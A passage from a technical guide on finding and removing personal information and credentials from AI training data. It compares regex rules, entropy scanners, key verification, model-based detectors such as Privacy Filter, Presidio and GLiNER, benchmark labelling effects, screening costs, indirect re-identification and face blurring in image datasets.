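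Suppose that one in every 1,000 sixteen-digit strings in a dataset is a real card number. A pattern that flags every such string has a precision of 0.1%. The Luhn test keeps the real number and about 100 of the other 999, which raises precision to about 1%. Each card company uses particular opening digits, so checking those helps too. About 17% of random sixteen-digit numbers begin with digits that the *mOSCAR* card pattern accepts. Together, the two tests would raise precision to nearly 6% if the list of opening digits is up to date. The *mOSCAR* list omits newer Mastercard numbers that begin with 2.

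### Rules for identifiers without a checksum

Phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) have no check digit, so a detector needs other evidence. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, combined regexes with rules that discard unlikely matches. These are the rules for phone numbers:

| Rule | What it discards |
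|---|---|
| The area code and the three digits after it must be valid | Numbers that begin with 0 or 1, or with an area code not in use |
| No warning word in the 20 characters before the match | Numbers that follow words such as "isbn", "patent" or "tracking" |
| Enough letters in the 50 characters before the match | Numbers in long lists of figures |
| The number must not be a known placeholder | 1234567890, or 3141592653 (the first digits of pi) |

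The list of placeholders also includes 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of integer can hold. This number appears in a lot of code, and the area code rule would not discard it, because 214 is a real area code in Dallas.

These rules can also discard real phone numbers. The detector would ignore a number that follows "for claims, call Ana on" because "claim" is one of the warning words.

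A valid IP address may not identify anyone. *StarCoder*, a 2023 project to build a language model for programming, ignored private addresses, which many home and office networks reuse, and the addresses of popular DNS servers, which many people use to look up website addresses. *StarCoder* also reports that a trained model found emails, IP addresses and keys better than regular expressions did.

### How precise the patterns are

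Subramani and colleagues tested their detectors on the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens from 22 sources, including research papers, web pages and programming forums. They compared these detectors with the patterns from *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD, 2023), which they considered the strongest regex-based detectors available.

The team checked 1,750 matches by hand, 250 for each type of identifier from each system. The new system had four types, because it treated US phone numbers with the +1 country code separately, and WIMBD had three. Of the 1,000 matches from the new system, 483 were real. The team then used the precision in the sample to estimate how many real identifiers the system had found in the whole Pile:

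| Identifier | Matches | Estimated real ones | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP address | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US phone number | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| US phone number with +1 | 0.17 million | 0.03 million | 17% |

Replacing every match with a placeholder would therefore alter about 8.3 million harmless strings. The loss is small for a dataset of this size, but it may matter in technical text, where the false matches include part numbers and other figures that a model should learn correctly.

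The new detectors were more precise than WIMBD in 17 of 20 comparisons (four types of identifier in five kinds of text). The gain was largest for phone numbers, where WIMBD's precision was close to zero. For IP addresses, the difference could be due to chance. The total of 17 somewhat overstates the improvement. WIMBD has no pattern for phone numbers with +1, and the team counted this as 0% precision, so up to five of the wins were automatic.

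Precision would be even lower if only personal details counted as correct matches. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing and harmless websites, leaves email addresses and phone numbers in the harmless pages because removing them would have required distinguishing personal details from customer support lines, which have the same format.

### What the audit could not measure

Subramani and colleagues checked only strings that a detector had flagged, so their audit measures the detector's precision but not its detection rate. We can't tell from the audit whether the detector found nearly all of the email addresses in the Pile or only half.

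They had good reasons not to measure the detection rate. People would have to read whole documents in search of missed identifiers, which takes far longer than checking flagged strings, and hiring many outside readers would expose the information the study was meant to protect. A maintainer could have a few trusted people read a random sample of unflagged documents, as described earlier. Planting invented phone numbers and counting how many the detector finds would be quicker, but would test only formats the maintainer had thought of.

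### Whether models repeat what patterns find

The 483 real identifiers also gave the team a way to test memorisation. Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the Pile. The researchers gave six of these models up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each identifier, then let them continue with the most likely next token each time. This is how often the smallest and largest models tested reproduced the identifier exactly:

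| Identifier | Number tested | 160 million parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP address | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| US phone number | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| US phone number with +1 | 81 | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All | 483 | 2.7% | 13.6% |

The phone number results come from very few cases, since 3.3% of 61 is two numbers. The largest model gave the right area code for 12 of the 61. An area code could reveal where a person lives, but a model might also guess it from a city mentioned nearby in the text.

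Some of the exact matches may also be guesses. If a page names a person and their employer, a model could work out the email address without memorising it. The study did not include addresses absent from the training data, which would have shown how often this happens. The results are still a good reason to care about the detection rate, because a model may repeat an address that the filter missed.

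### What open datasets remove

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token collection of web text in which the maintainers replaced email addresses and public IP addresses but did not remove phone numbers. Hugging Face, which publishes FineWeb, made the same choice for its later collection of PDF text, FinePDFs, and explains in its documentation that phone patterns had too many false positives. An implied precision of 22% on the Pile supports that decision, but the decision leaves real phone numbers in the data. Hugging Face says that some personal information very likely remains and offers a form for requesting its removal.

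Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) present eight terabytes of openly licensed text in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They used regexes to remove email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the version they trained their own models on. The Common Pile itself is a separate, relatively raw release, so a developer who downloads it needs to repeat this step.

In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) cover more types, including card numbers and IBANs (international bank account numbers). They used regexes and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that can also recognise names, but they do not list names among the types they removed. They describe the resulting privacy protection as limited. Most of the dataset's text comes from old newspapers and books, so many of the people named in it are probably dead.

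The South Korean company SK Telecom trained its open model A.X K2 on public datasets and text it had collected itself. According to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company masked mainly emails and numeric identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the text it had collected and reviewed its rules for false positives.

| Dataset | Emails | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Card and bank numbers |
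|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Yes | Public ones only | No | No |
| Common Pile, training version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| German Commons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A.X K2, company's own text | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

None of the four lists names or credentials among the things it removes.

SK Telecom did not screen the public datasets again, because their publishers already had their own procedures. One of those datasets was FineWeb2, whose maintainers, like FineWeb's, replaced only email and IP addresses. So although the company masked phone numbers in its own text, it apparently trained on unmasked ones from FineWeb2. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reliance on dataset publishers for an Italian language model trained partly on FineWeb2 and FinePDFs. If a publisher does not screen for a type of identifier, many developers who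 use its data may not either.

### Why names remain

A person's name has no fixed format. A pattern for two capitalised words would match "New York" and "Happy Birthday", and a list of known names would match "Rose", "Mark" and "Will" wherever they began a sentence. The list would also miss names not on it, which are more likely to come from groups its author knew less about.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared regexes with Presidio on the kind of text that companies send to language models. Presidio caught all of the personal information, while regexes caught 88.9% and missed names they had not been given in advance. Regexes would probably catch less in a web crawl, because every design in the test was given the name of the person whose text it was handling, and a maintainer has no such list for the millions of people whose data a crawl contains.

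The advantage of regexes is speed. They took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per text, compared with 37.59 for Presidio. At those speeds, one machine processing 260 million similar texts one at a time would need about 14 hours with regexes and 113 days with Presidio.

Some maintainers treat the identifiers they can detect as a sign that a page contains others they can't. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier web dataset, dropped any page with six or more emails, phone numbers or IP addresses, because such a page was more likely to expose other personal information. This rule could remove a staff directory, including its names, but it could miss a page about one person's medical history, which may contain no contact details.

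### How scanners find credentials

Many companies give their API keys a recognisable beginning so that scanners can find leaked ones. Google's start with "AIza", and many Amazon Web Services (AWS) key identifiers start with "AKIA". An AWS identifier is useless without a second, secret part. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of keys exposed on popular websites, therefore uses TruffleHog, a scanner that can capture both parts.

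Other credentials have no standard beginning, so scanners often look for strings that seem random. A common measure is *entropy*. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the string made up by each different character,

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

"passwordpassword" has 16 characters but only seven different letters, which gives an entropy of 2.75. A string of 16 different characters has an entropy of 4. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 would flag the second string and ignore the first.

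A scanner that ignores "passwordpassword" will miss it when somebody uses it as a password. The scanner also flags many harmless strings, such as file hashes and images encoded as text, so a dataset that includes SHA-256 hashes as a defence against poisoning could trigger an alarm for every record. Scanners can reduce these errors by looking for nearby words such as "password" or "secret", but passwords remain difficult to detect even for trained models. The *StarCoder* model had an F1 of 73% on passwords, compared with more than 90% on names, emails and IP addresses.

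The most precise check is to try the key. If the service accepts it, the key is *live* and almost certainly not a false positive.

Truffle Security, the company that makes TruffleHog, ran this check on the 2.67 billion pages of the December 2024 Common Crawl archive. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports 11,908 live credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. They included nearly 1,500 keys for the email marketing service Mailchimp. Most credentials appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. A maintainer could therefore remove many copies by searching for each known key, without running the full scanner again.

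The title overstates the evidence, because Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl, not the data that DeepSeek had selected from it. Website developers had left many of the keys in the code behind their pages, and a maintainer who extracts only the readable text would probably remove much of that code. The number of keys in the raw archive is therefore a poor estimate of the number in a finished text dataset, although a dataset of computer code would lose far fewer keys.

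The number of live keys is also a minimum for the archive itself. Leon writes that far more strings looked like credentials but failed verification or could not be verified. Some were examples from tutorials or keys their owners had cancelled. Others may have been live, because a scanner cannot test the password to a private company network and may not support every service.

### Keys that become secret later

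A key can also be harmless when a maintainer releases a dataset and become dangerous later. For years, Google told developers that they could safely put certain API keys in public web pages, for instance to display a map. These keys identified a project for billing and did not protect private data. Google later let the same keys work with its AI service, Gemini. If anyone on a project turned Gemini on, strangers could use an old map key to access the project's uploaded files or run up charges.

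Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 Common Crawl archive. One belonged to Google and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. A scanner that tested the key then would have correctly classified it as harmless.

Google began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini after Truffle Security reported them. But a maintainer cannot recall every copy of a released dataset, so it is safer to remove anything formatted like a key, even if it does not yet give access to anything.

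### Whether a maintainer may test a key

Testing a key means using someone else's credential without asking them. Many countries prohibit unauthorised access to computer systems, and finding a key on a public page does not give the finder permission to use it. A maintainer who wants to test keys should get legal advice first, since whether a test is legal may depend on the country, the service and what the test does.

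The case for testing whether a credential works is that it can prevent harm at little risk. The test can be a request that changes nothing and reveals very little. For AWS keys, *Keys on Doormats* used a request that returns only the identity of the key's holder. A confirmed live key is also a much stronger reason to contact a company than a string that only looks like a key.

Permission from the service provider to test a key helps, but may not be enough when the key belongs to someone else. Google confirmed that the request Truffle Security used to test one of Google's own keys was within the scope of its programme for reporting security flaws. Most of the other keys belonged to customers, who had not agreed to any testing.

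A maintainer preparing a dataset rarely needs to test whether a key is live. The key should be removed either way, because a model gains almost nothing from seeing live or cancelled keys. Testing mainly helps decide whom to warn, which the provider can do from its own records. When Truffle Security found that it could not realistically contact about 12,000 website owners, it went to the most affected providers instead, and they cancelled or replaced several thousand keys. A maintainer could also send untested keys to providers, preferably before releasing the dataset.

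## Finding personal information with models that read context

"Rose" can be a person's name or a flower, and the rest of the sentence usually makes clear which is meant. Models trained to use the surrounding words find many names and street addresses that regular expressions miss. They also need much more computing power, and their published scores depend heavily on who labeled the test data and what rules they followed.

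### How Privacy Filter labels a sentence

Most of these detectors use *token classification*. The model gives every token a probability for each of several labels. A *decoder* then uses these probabilities to join tokens into *spans*, such as a full name.

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in April 2026, works this way. In its model card, OpenAI (2026) gives the example "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890." The model flags the name, the address and the phone number. It has eight categories:

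| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Person | Names of private people, and usernames that identify them |
| Address | Places associated with a private person |
| Email | Personal email addresses |
| Phone | Phone numbers of private people |
| Date | Dates that identify a private person, such as a date of birth |
| URL | Web or IP addresses that identify a private person or serve a private audience |
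| Account number | Bank, card and other account numbers |
| Secret | Passwords, API keys and other credentials |

Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a span, continues it, ends it or is the whole span. A label for ordinary text brings the total to 33. "Ben" should be labeled as the start of a person span and "Morgan" as its end.

Choosing the most probable label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Here are some invented probabilities for the name, treating each word as one token and ignoring the other categories:

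| Token | Begins | Continues | Ends | Whole span | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Morgan | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The top label for "Ben" is "begins" and the top label for "Morgan" is "ordinary text", but a span that begins must also end. The decoder therefore compares whole sequences of labels and considers only valid ones. If "lives" is certainly ordinary text, these are the three most probable:

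| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Ben Morgan" is a name | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Only "Ben" is a name | 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 |
| Neither word is a name | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 |

The decoder chooses the first and flags the full name. (It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best sequence without listing them all.)

A maintainer can adjust the decoder without retraining the model. For example, they could make spans harder to start by dividing a reading's score by three for every span in it. "Ben Morgan" would then score 0.067, less than the 0.09 for no name, and the decoder would flag nothing. Making spans easier to start catches more names but causes more false alarms, much like lowering a threshold.

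### What context adds

Privacy Filter began as an ordinary language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. OpenAI changed it so that each of its eight layers connects a token with up to 128 tokens on either side, and trained it to output labels instead of text.

To measure how much the model depends on context, OpenAI tested it on about 1,200 short examples in each of three forms. It found 31.8% of phone numbers that stood alone, 57.4% of those followed by a phrase such as "is my home landline number", and 91.9% when the phrase came first. A regular expression can match a phone number without such a phrase, so a maintainer who wants to find numbers that stand alone should run both. The model is better than a regular expression at finding disguised addresses such as "anna at example dot org". It found 97.6% of such emails and web addresses in a small test of 85 examples,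 although only 56.1% of its flags were correct.

In another test, a writer announced that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. The model missed more of these numbers when more text separated them from the clue.

OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to leave public information unmasked, so it uses a narrower definition of personal information than the GDPR does. The model has difficulty distinguishing public from private information. In the example email in OpenAI's announcement, it masks a product launch date, which identifies nobody. A maintainer who wants a different definition has to train the model further, because its categories are fixed.

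### Presidio, GLiNER and prompted language models

Microsoft's Presidio combines pattern matching with a general-purpose model that finds names and places. It does not distinguish private people from public ones.

GLiNER is a family of models that search text for categories the user names when running the search. A maintainer can search for "patient number" or "school" without retraining the model, but the popular versions process the category names again with every text, so longer lists take longer to run. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a version that covers 42 types of personal information and was trained on 4,910 synthetic texts.

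A prompted language model is even more flexible because the maintainer can describe what to look for. The model returns a list of strings, and a program finds each one in the text. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* is closer in design to Privacy Filter, but it also gives each whole conversation a sensitivity score.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared several of these on 32 benchmarks covering 14 languages. These are the F1 scores on six English sets of personal information, for exact spans and without any extra training:

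| Test data | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, general | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron, general | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Customer support | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Financial documents | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Medical questions | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Legal questions | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did best on the medical, legal and financial texts. Privacy Filter's F1 for a given type of personal information also varies with the data. For people's names, it was 0.80 in the financial documents but 0.39 in customer support messages.

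On most of these sets, Privacy Filter finds much of the personal information but also flags too much harmless text. In the medical questions, it detected 82% of the personal information, but only 32% of its flags were correct. Uppala tells engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance, but these figures are the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of harmless text that gets flagged.

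### Why one model can score 96% and 86% on the same data

OpenAI announced an F1 of 96% for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, the same AI4Privacy dataset on which Uppala measured 86%. Part of the difference is that OpenAI scored individual tokens rather than complete spans. A detector that flags "Ben" but not "Morgan" finds half the tokens of the name but no complete span. For exact spans, OpenAI's own F1 is 92.6%. The gap between token and span scores is wider for credentials in computer code, where the F1 is 84% for tokens and 62% for spans. OpenAI also left out categories that its model does not support and corrected some labels by rule before calculating even its "baseline" score, which may explain the rest of the difference from Uppala's result.

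A further correction raised the score to 97.4%. A reasoning model reviewed spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset had not labeled, and judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal information. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them, so by the 3/n rule at most about 3% are likely to be wrong. The correction probably made the labels more accurate, but it fixed only omissions that Privacy Filter had found. Another model that found other unlabeled names would still lose points for them.

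The SPY benchmark, the source of the medical and legal questions, labels only information about the person asking. If a patient gives their doctor's phone number, flagging it counts as an error. Privacy Filter's precision is 32% partly because it also flags other people's information. After OpenAI trained it on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its token F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96.

Maintainers who can label some of their own data may do better with a smaller model. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on 500 AI4Privacy examples, and it scored 0.89, compared with 0.86 for Privacy Filter. On French, German and Spanish customer support messages, XLM-RoBERTa needed only 100 examples to score higher than Privacy Filter. However, XLM-RoBERTa got credit for any span that overlapped the correct one, while Privacy Filter had to match it exactly, so the number of examples needed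 to outperform Privacy Filter is probably higher.

Companies and researchers tend to find that their own detector is best. Zaratiana and colleagues report that theirs outperforms Privacy Filter on SPY. *Meddies-PII* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.88 for its own model on its own benchmark, compared with 0.54 for Privacy Filter. Constantin (2026), in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*, describes a Lisbon company whose model missed 8.3% of private data on the company's own benchmark, while Google's tool missed 59.5%. This can happen without cheating, because when the same people choose both the training data and the test data, the model learns the definition of personal information that the test uses.

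### How far label mapping explains the low scores on PIIBench

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combines ten public datasets into one benchmark by mapping more than 80 kinds of label to 48 types. Jha tested eight detectors, not including Privacy Filter, and Presidio scored highest with an F1 of 0.139 for exact spans. Jha concludes that existing detectors work only on the kind of data they were trained on.

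Much of the test has little to do with personal information, though. Of the 3,383 labeled spans, 873 are financial items from company reports, such as revenue and total assets. Another 294 are organisations and companies. A privacy detector should ignore nearly all of these, but the benchmark counts each one it ignores as a miss.

Translating the labels also distorts the scores. The translation puts gender, age, height and eye colour under "person", so a detector that correctly finds only names is counted as missing them. Presidio has patterns for IP addresses and international bank account numbers, but Jha lists both as types Presidio does not cover and gives it zero for them. The most likely cause is a missing entry in the table that translates Presidio's labels.

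Presidio scored above zero on only five types: places, people, dates, emails and US Social Security numbers. These make up 1,248 of the 3,383 spans, so finding them all with no false alarms would still give a detection rate of only 37% and an F1 of 0.54. Presidio found about 430 spans, roughly a third of those 1,248. The choice and translation of labels therefore explain a large part of the low score, but not all of it. Span boundaries may explain some of the rest, since marking "Ben Morgan" as a single span would count as an error in a dataset that labels first and last names separately.

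### Mathematics tutoring

The wrong detector can flag useful text as personal information. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 online tutoring sessions containing about 2,000 pieces of personal information. Presidio found 75% to 78% of them, but its precision was between 0.23 and 0.25, depending on which language model it used for names, so about three-quarters of the items it flagged were not personal information.

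Most of the false alarms were numbers. Presidio flagged 3,386 harmless strings as dates, probably including fractions such as 4/12. The sessions contained only three real dates. It also flagged 344 harmless strings as driving licence numbers. Based on the published counts, switching off date detection alone would have raised precision from 25% to about 60% while missing at most three real dates. A maintainer can find faults like this by counting the flags in each category before reading any of them.

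The tutoring company had already run its own version of Presidio on the original sessions, but it missed 159 names. Capitalization and punctuation affected whether Presidio detected a name. In examples the team wrote to reproduce the problem, it found "hey Olivia" but missed "hey olivia".

Prompted language models were far more precise:

| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
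| Presidio, better version | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, basic prompt | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic prompt | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which passages are mathematical | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Zhou and colleagues credit the improvement over Presidio to prompts that mention mathematics, but the basic prompt did almost as well. The comparison may also have favored the language models, because another language model had helped label which strings were personal information and had written replacements for the real names. In passages full of mathematics, Presidio found more of the personal information (72%) than Gemini 3 Pro did (62% at best).

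### The Cisco comparison

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, October 2026) measured how much the labels affect a comparison of detectors. Hsu and Berlin, both researchers at Cisco, wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of identifier, such as passport and phone numbers. They used GPT-5 Mini to relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets with these definitions, then trained a small detector on the result. They compared it with Privacy Filter and two GLiNER models, one from NVIDIA and one from Fastino, the company behind GLiNER2-PII.

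Hsu and Berlin's way of setting thresholds is a good model for maintainers. PII-TRACE, a 2026 benchmark of long conversations with AI assistants, had found that detectors with high benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless text. So Hsu and Berlin ran every detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured detection rates on two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron, using both the new and the original labels.

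Neither the texts nor the detectors' output changed between the two figures in each cell, only the labels. These are the results on AI4Privacy, with the new labels first. A dash means that the detector had no matching category:

| Identifier | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 92.3% / 23.7% | 49.4% / 12.6% | – | – |
| Driving licence | 90.9% / 30.6% | – | 72.3% / 18.5% | – |
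| Passport | 96.7% / 74.0% | – | 82.5% / 19.7% | – |
| Tax number | 85.4% / 39.4% | 63.7% / 24.3% | 39.5% / 11.0% | – |
| Credit card | 97.6% / 95.5% | 68.5% / 57.3% | 56.8% / 41.6% | – |
| Phone number | 90.4% / 79.7% | 80.8% / 74.3% | 93.5% / 88.6% | 94.8% / 95.3% |
| Email address | 99.9% / 100% | 98.3% / 98.3% | 98.2% / 98.3% | 99.0% / 99.0% |

The detection rate for Social Security numbers fell by 69 points. In the first five categories, 59% to 86% of the examples that were positive under either set of labels were positive only under the original labels. One of them reads "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", where the original label for YV9022888 is passport number. Whoever generated the sentence presumably put a passport number there, but a reader can't know that. Words such as "passport" or "SSN" appeared in 54.2% of the examples on which the labels agreed and in 0.24% of those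 that were positive only under the original labels.

The new labels may also be wrong, however. When two other language models judged a sample of these disagreements, one chose the new label only 68% of the time and the other 72%. One of the harder cases was a number that had the format of a Swiss social security number but appeared in a sentence that gave no context for it.

Labels can also change the size of the winner's lead. The original Nemotron labels mostly omit IP addresses inside web addresses, while the new ones include them. Cisco's lead over the GLiNER models on IP addresses was 0.4 and 7.8 points under the original labels, but 27 and 33 points under the new ones. Over both benchmarks, Cisco's detector came first in 11 of 14 comparisons with the new labels and in 9 with the original labels, which it had never seen in training. So it seems to be a good detector under either set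 of labels, although Privacy Filter found more of the phone numbers in AI4Privacy.

Hsu and Berlin also used the new definitions to judge which flags on the real conversations were false alarms, which could have favoured the Cisco detector. They repeated the test with a limit of 0.5%, counting every flag as a false alarm. Their detector then led in 12 comparisons with the new labels and 9 with the original ones, so the definitions probably don't explain the result.

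Even a false positive rate of 0.1% is high for a rare identifier. Phone numbers appeared in 0.41% of the real conversations. At that prevalence and the detection rate in the table, Cisco's precision on phone numbers would be about 79%. Its precision on passport numbers would be about 1% if one document in 100,000 contained one. The 0.1% limit applies to each category separately, so 12 categories together could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of a dataset.

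### Languages, scripts and names

Detection rates are lower in many languages other than English. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on simple sentences in which a phrase such as "my phone number is" came before the identifier. Privacy Filter found 95.6% of the identifiers in English, 82.1% in Korean, 79.3% in Russian, 71.9% in Arabic and 71.5% in Turkish. It missed identifiers in Turkish about six times as often as in English. An overall score can hide this gap, since the combined detection rate would be about 94% in a dataset with 95% English and 5% Turkish text.

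The gaps for Cisco's detector and the GLiNER models look similar. On credit card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels counted, these were the detection rates:

| Language | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 65.5% |
| German | 98.9% | 61.5% |
| Italian | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Hindi | 65.3% | 41.1% |
| Telugu | 65.4% | 50.6% |

Uppala reports far lower F1 scores for Privacy Filter outside the Latin alphabet than OpenAI does. Uppala's were 0.03 in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi, while OpenAI's own synthetic tests gave 0.90 in Russian and 0.88 in Arabic, which use the same two scripts. But OpenAI tested all kinds of personal information, whereas Uppala tested only people's names in general text such as encyclopedia articles. Many of those people are presumably public figures, whom Privacy Filter should ignore. Script does not fully explain the low scores,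 because in Uppala's test the model scored higher in Hindi (0.27) than in Italian (0.05) or Portuguese (0.07). Uppala found no consistent link between the model's scores and how many tokens it splits a language's words into. Too little training text in some languages is a more likely cause.

Names also vary within a language. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional customs, so people from minorities may be more exposed than the average score implies. More suitable training data can probably help. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* reports that GPT-4o-mini, after fine-tuning on educational text, gave consistent results across cultural backgrounds and genders. Before relying on any detector, a maintainer could put invented names from each community in the dataset into the same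 sentences and compare how many the detector finds for each community.

### What it costs to screen a billion documents

Hsu and Berlin timed the four detectors on 600 real conversations of mixed length, using one graphics card. The last two columns scale their speeds up to a billion documents, with an assumed price of $2 per hour for the card:

| Detector | Records per second | Hours for a billion | Cost |
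|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 59.65 | 4,700 | $9,300 |
| Fastino GLiNER2 | 30.78 | 9,000 | $18,000 |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 13.43 | 20,700 | $41,000 |
| Privacy Filter | 6.05 | 45,900 | $92,000 |

At 6.05 documents per second, Privacy Filter would need about 165 million seconds, or 45,900 hours, to process a billion documents on one card. That is more than five years, but 100 cards would finish in 19 days. The actual time depends on how long the documents are. Better software might make Privacy Filter faster, because it uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters on each token, fewer than the 141 million total in Cisco's model.

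A prompted language model would have to read about 934 billion tokens if the documents were as long as those in the Olmo 3 pool. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, reading them would cost $934,000, excluding the cost of generating answers.

Using a fast detector first makes the slower ones practical. If Cisco's detector flagged 5% of the documents and Privacy Filter checked only those, the two would take about 7,000 hours instead of 45,900. The second detector can remove false alarms but cannot find anything the first one missed, so the first needs a low threshold. The first also has to cover the right categories, and Cisco's detector does not look for names or street addresses, which are the main reason to use a model instead of patterns.

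### When no span identifies anyone

All these detectors look for strings to flag, but a text can identify its writer without containing any. Imagine a forum post by a nurse in a town of 40,000 people who mentions having a twin, growing up abroad and being treated for depression. Suppose that one resident in 200 is a nurse, one in 40 has a twin and one in 10 grew up abroad. If these facts are unrelated, the number of residents who match all three is about

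40,000 × 1/200 × 1/40 × 1/10 = 0.5

The nurse is therefore quite likely to be the only match. Privacy Filter has no category for jobs, relatives or illnesses, so it would probably flag nothing in the post. A neighbour, or a language model with access to enough local information, could identify the author.

The details may also be spread over a long conversation. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) notes that a detector cannot follow this build-up if it examines one message at a time. The paper proposes collecting the details from successive messages and recording which speaker each one came from. Otherwise, a detector might combine a user's job with a friend's home town and overestimate the risk to both. A maintainer could also collect details this way from all the posts under one username, if the dataset still groups them.

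When a detector misses an ordinary identifier, the surrounding context also affects how easily someone can recover it from the trained model. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal information. Knowing even a little about a person's situation made that person's details substantially easier to recover. A missed email address is therefore more exposed if the record also describes the owner's symptoms.

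A prompted language model is the most practical way to look for indirect identification, because it can process a whole record at once. The maintainer can prompt it to list the details that narrow down who the writer is and to estimate how many people fit them all. That estimate will often rest on guesses about how common a detail is, and the guesses are likely to be worst for small places that the model's training data barely covers. Benchmarks that score spans cannot measure how well this works. They have no label for the nurse's post, so they score a detector that flags nothing in it as fully correct.

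## Finding personal information in images

The nurse's forum post could identify its writer only through several clues combined, but a clear photograph of a face can identify someone by itself. Captions and hidden metadata can also give a person away, so a maintainer needs several tools:

| What to find | How to look | What tends to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | A face detector marks each face and a program blurs it | Small, dark or partly hidden faces |
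| Passports, bank cards, résumés | Text recognition turns writing in the picture into ordinary text, which text detectors then screen | Writing that the program misreads |
| The same documents, by layout | A classifier trained on labeled pictures | Documents unlike its training examples |
| Medical images | Text recognition for printed names, and a classifier for the type of picture | Patients whom only the caption names |
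| Names in captions | Ordinary text detectors | Uncommon names |
| Names and locations in metadata | Delete all metadata | Nothing |

Researchers have checked some of these tools on CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions, released in 2023. Its maintainers ran a free face detector, SCRFD, on every picture and published the position of each face it found. The download program blurs those areas by default. Because the maintainers distribute links rather than pictures, they cannot alter the originals, and a user can turn the blurring off and use the published positions to find the faces.

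### How many faces the detector missed in testing

*DataComp* (2023), the maintainers' own account, compares SCRFD with Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, on 3,293 random pictures. A picture counted as a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face. These counts follow from the published rates:

| | SCRFD | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 528 pictures with faces | 50 (9.5%) | 33 (6.3%) |
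| False alarms, out of 2,765 without | 152 (5.5%) | 80 (2.9%) |
| Precision | 76% | 86% |

The maintainers reasonably cared more about misses than false alarms, because blurring something that isn't a face does little harm. But 50 misses in 3,293 pictures is a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, about 194 million of 12.8 billion pictures would have at least one visible face left unblurred. The test was small, so the 95% range is wide, roughly 140 million to 250 million.

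### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues checked the dataset independently, downloading a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million records, in April 2025 with the default settings. About 21% of the pictures were no longer available. Software flagged suspicious records, people reviewed them, and the team counted only the cases that reviewers confirmed. The team then scaled up these counts to estimate totals for the whole dataset.

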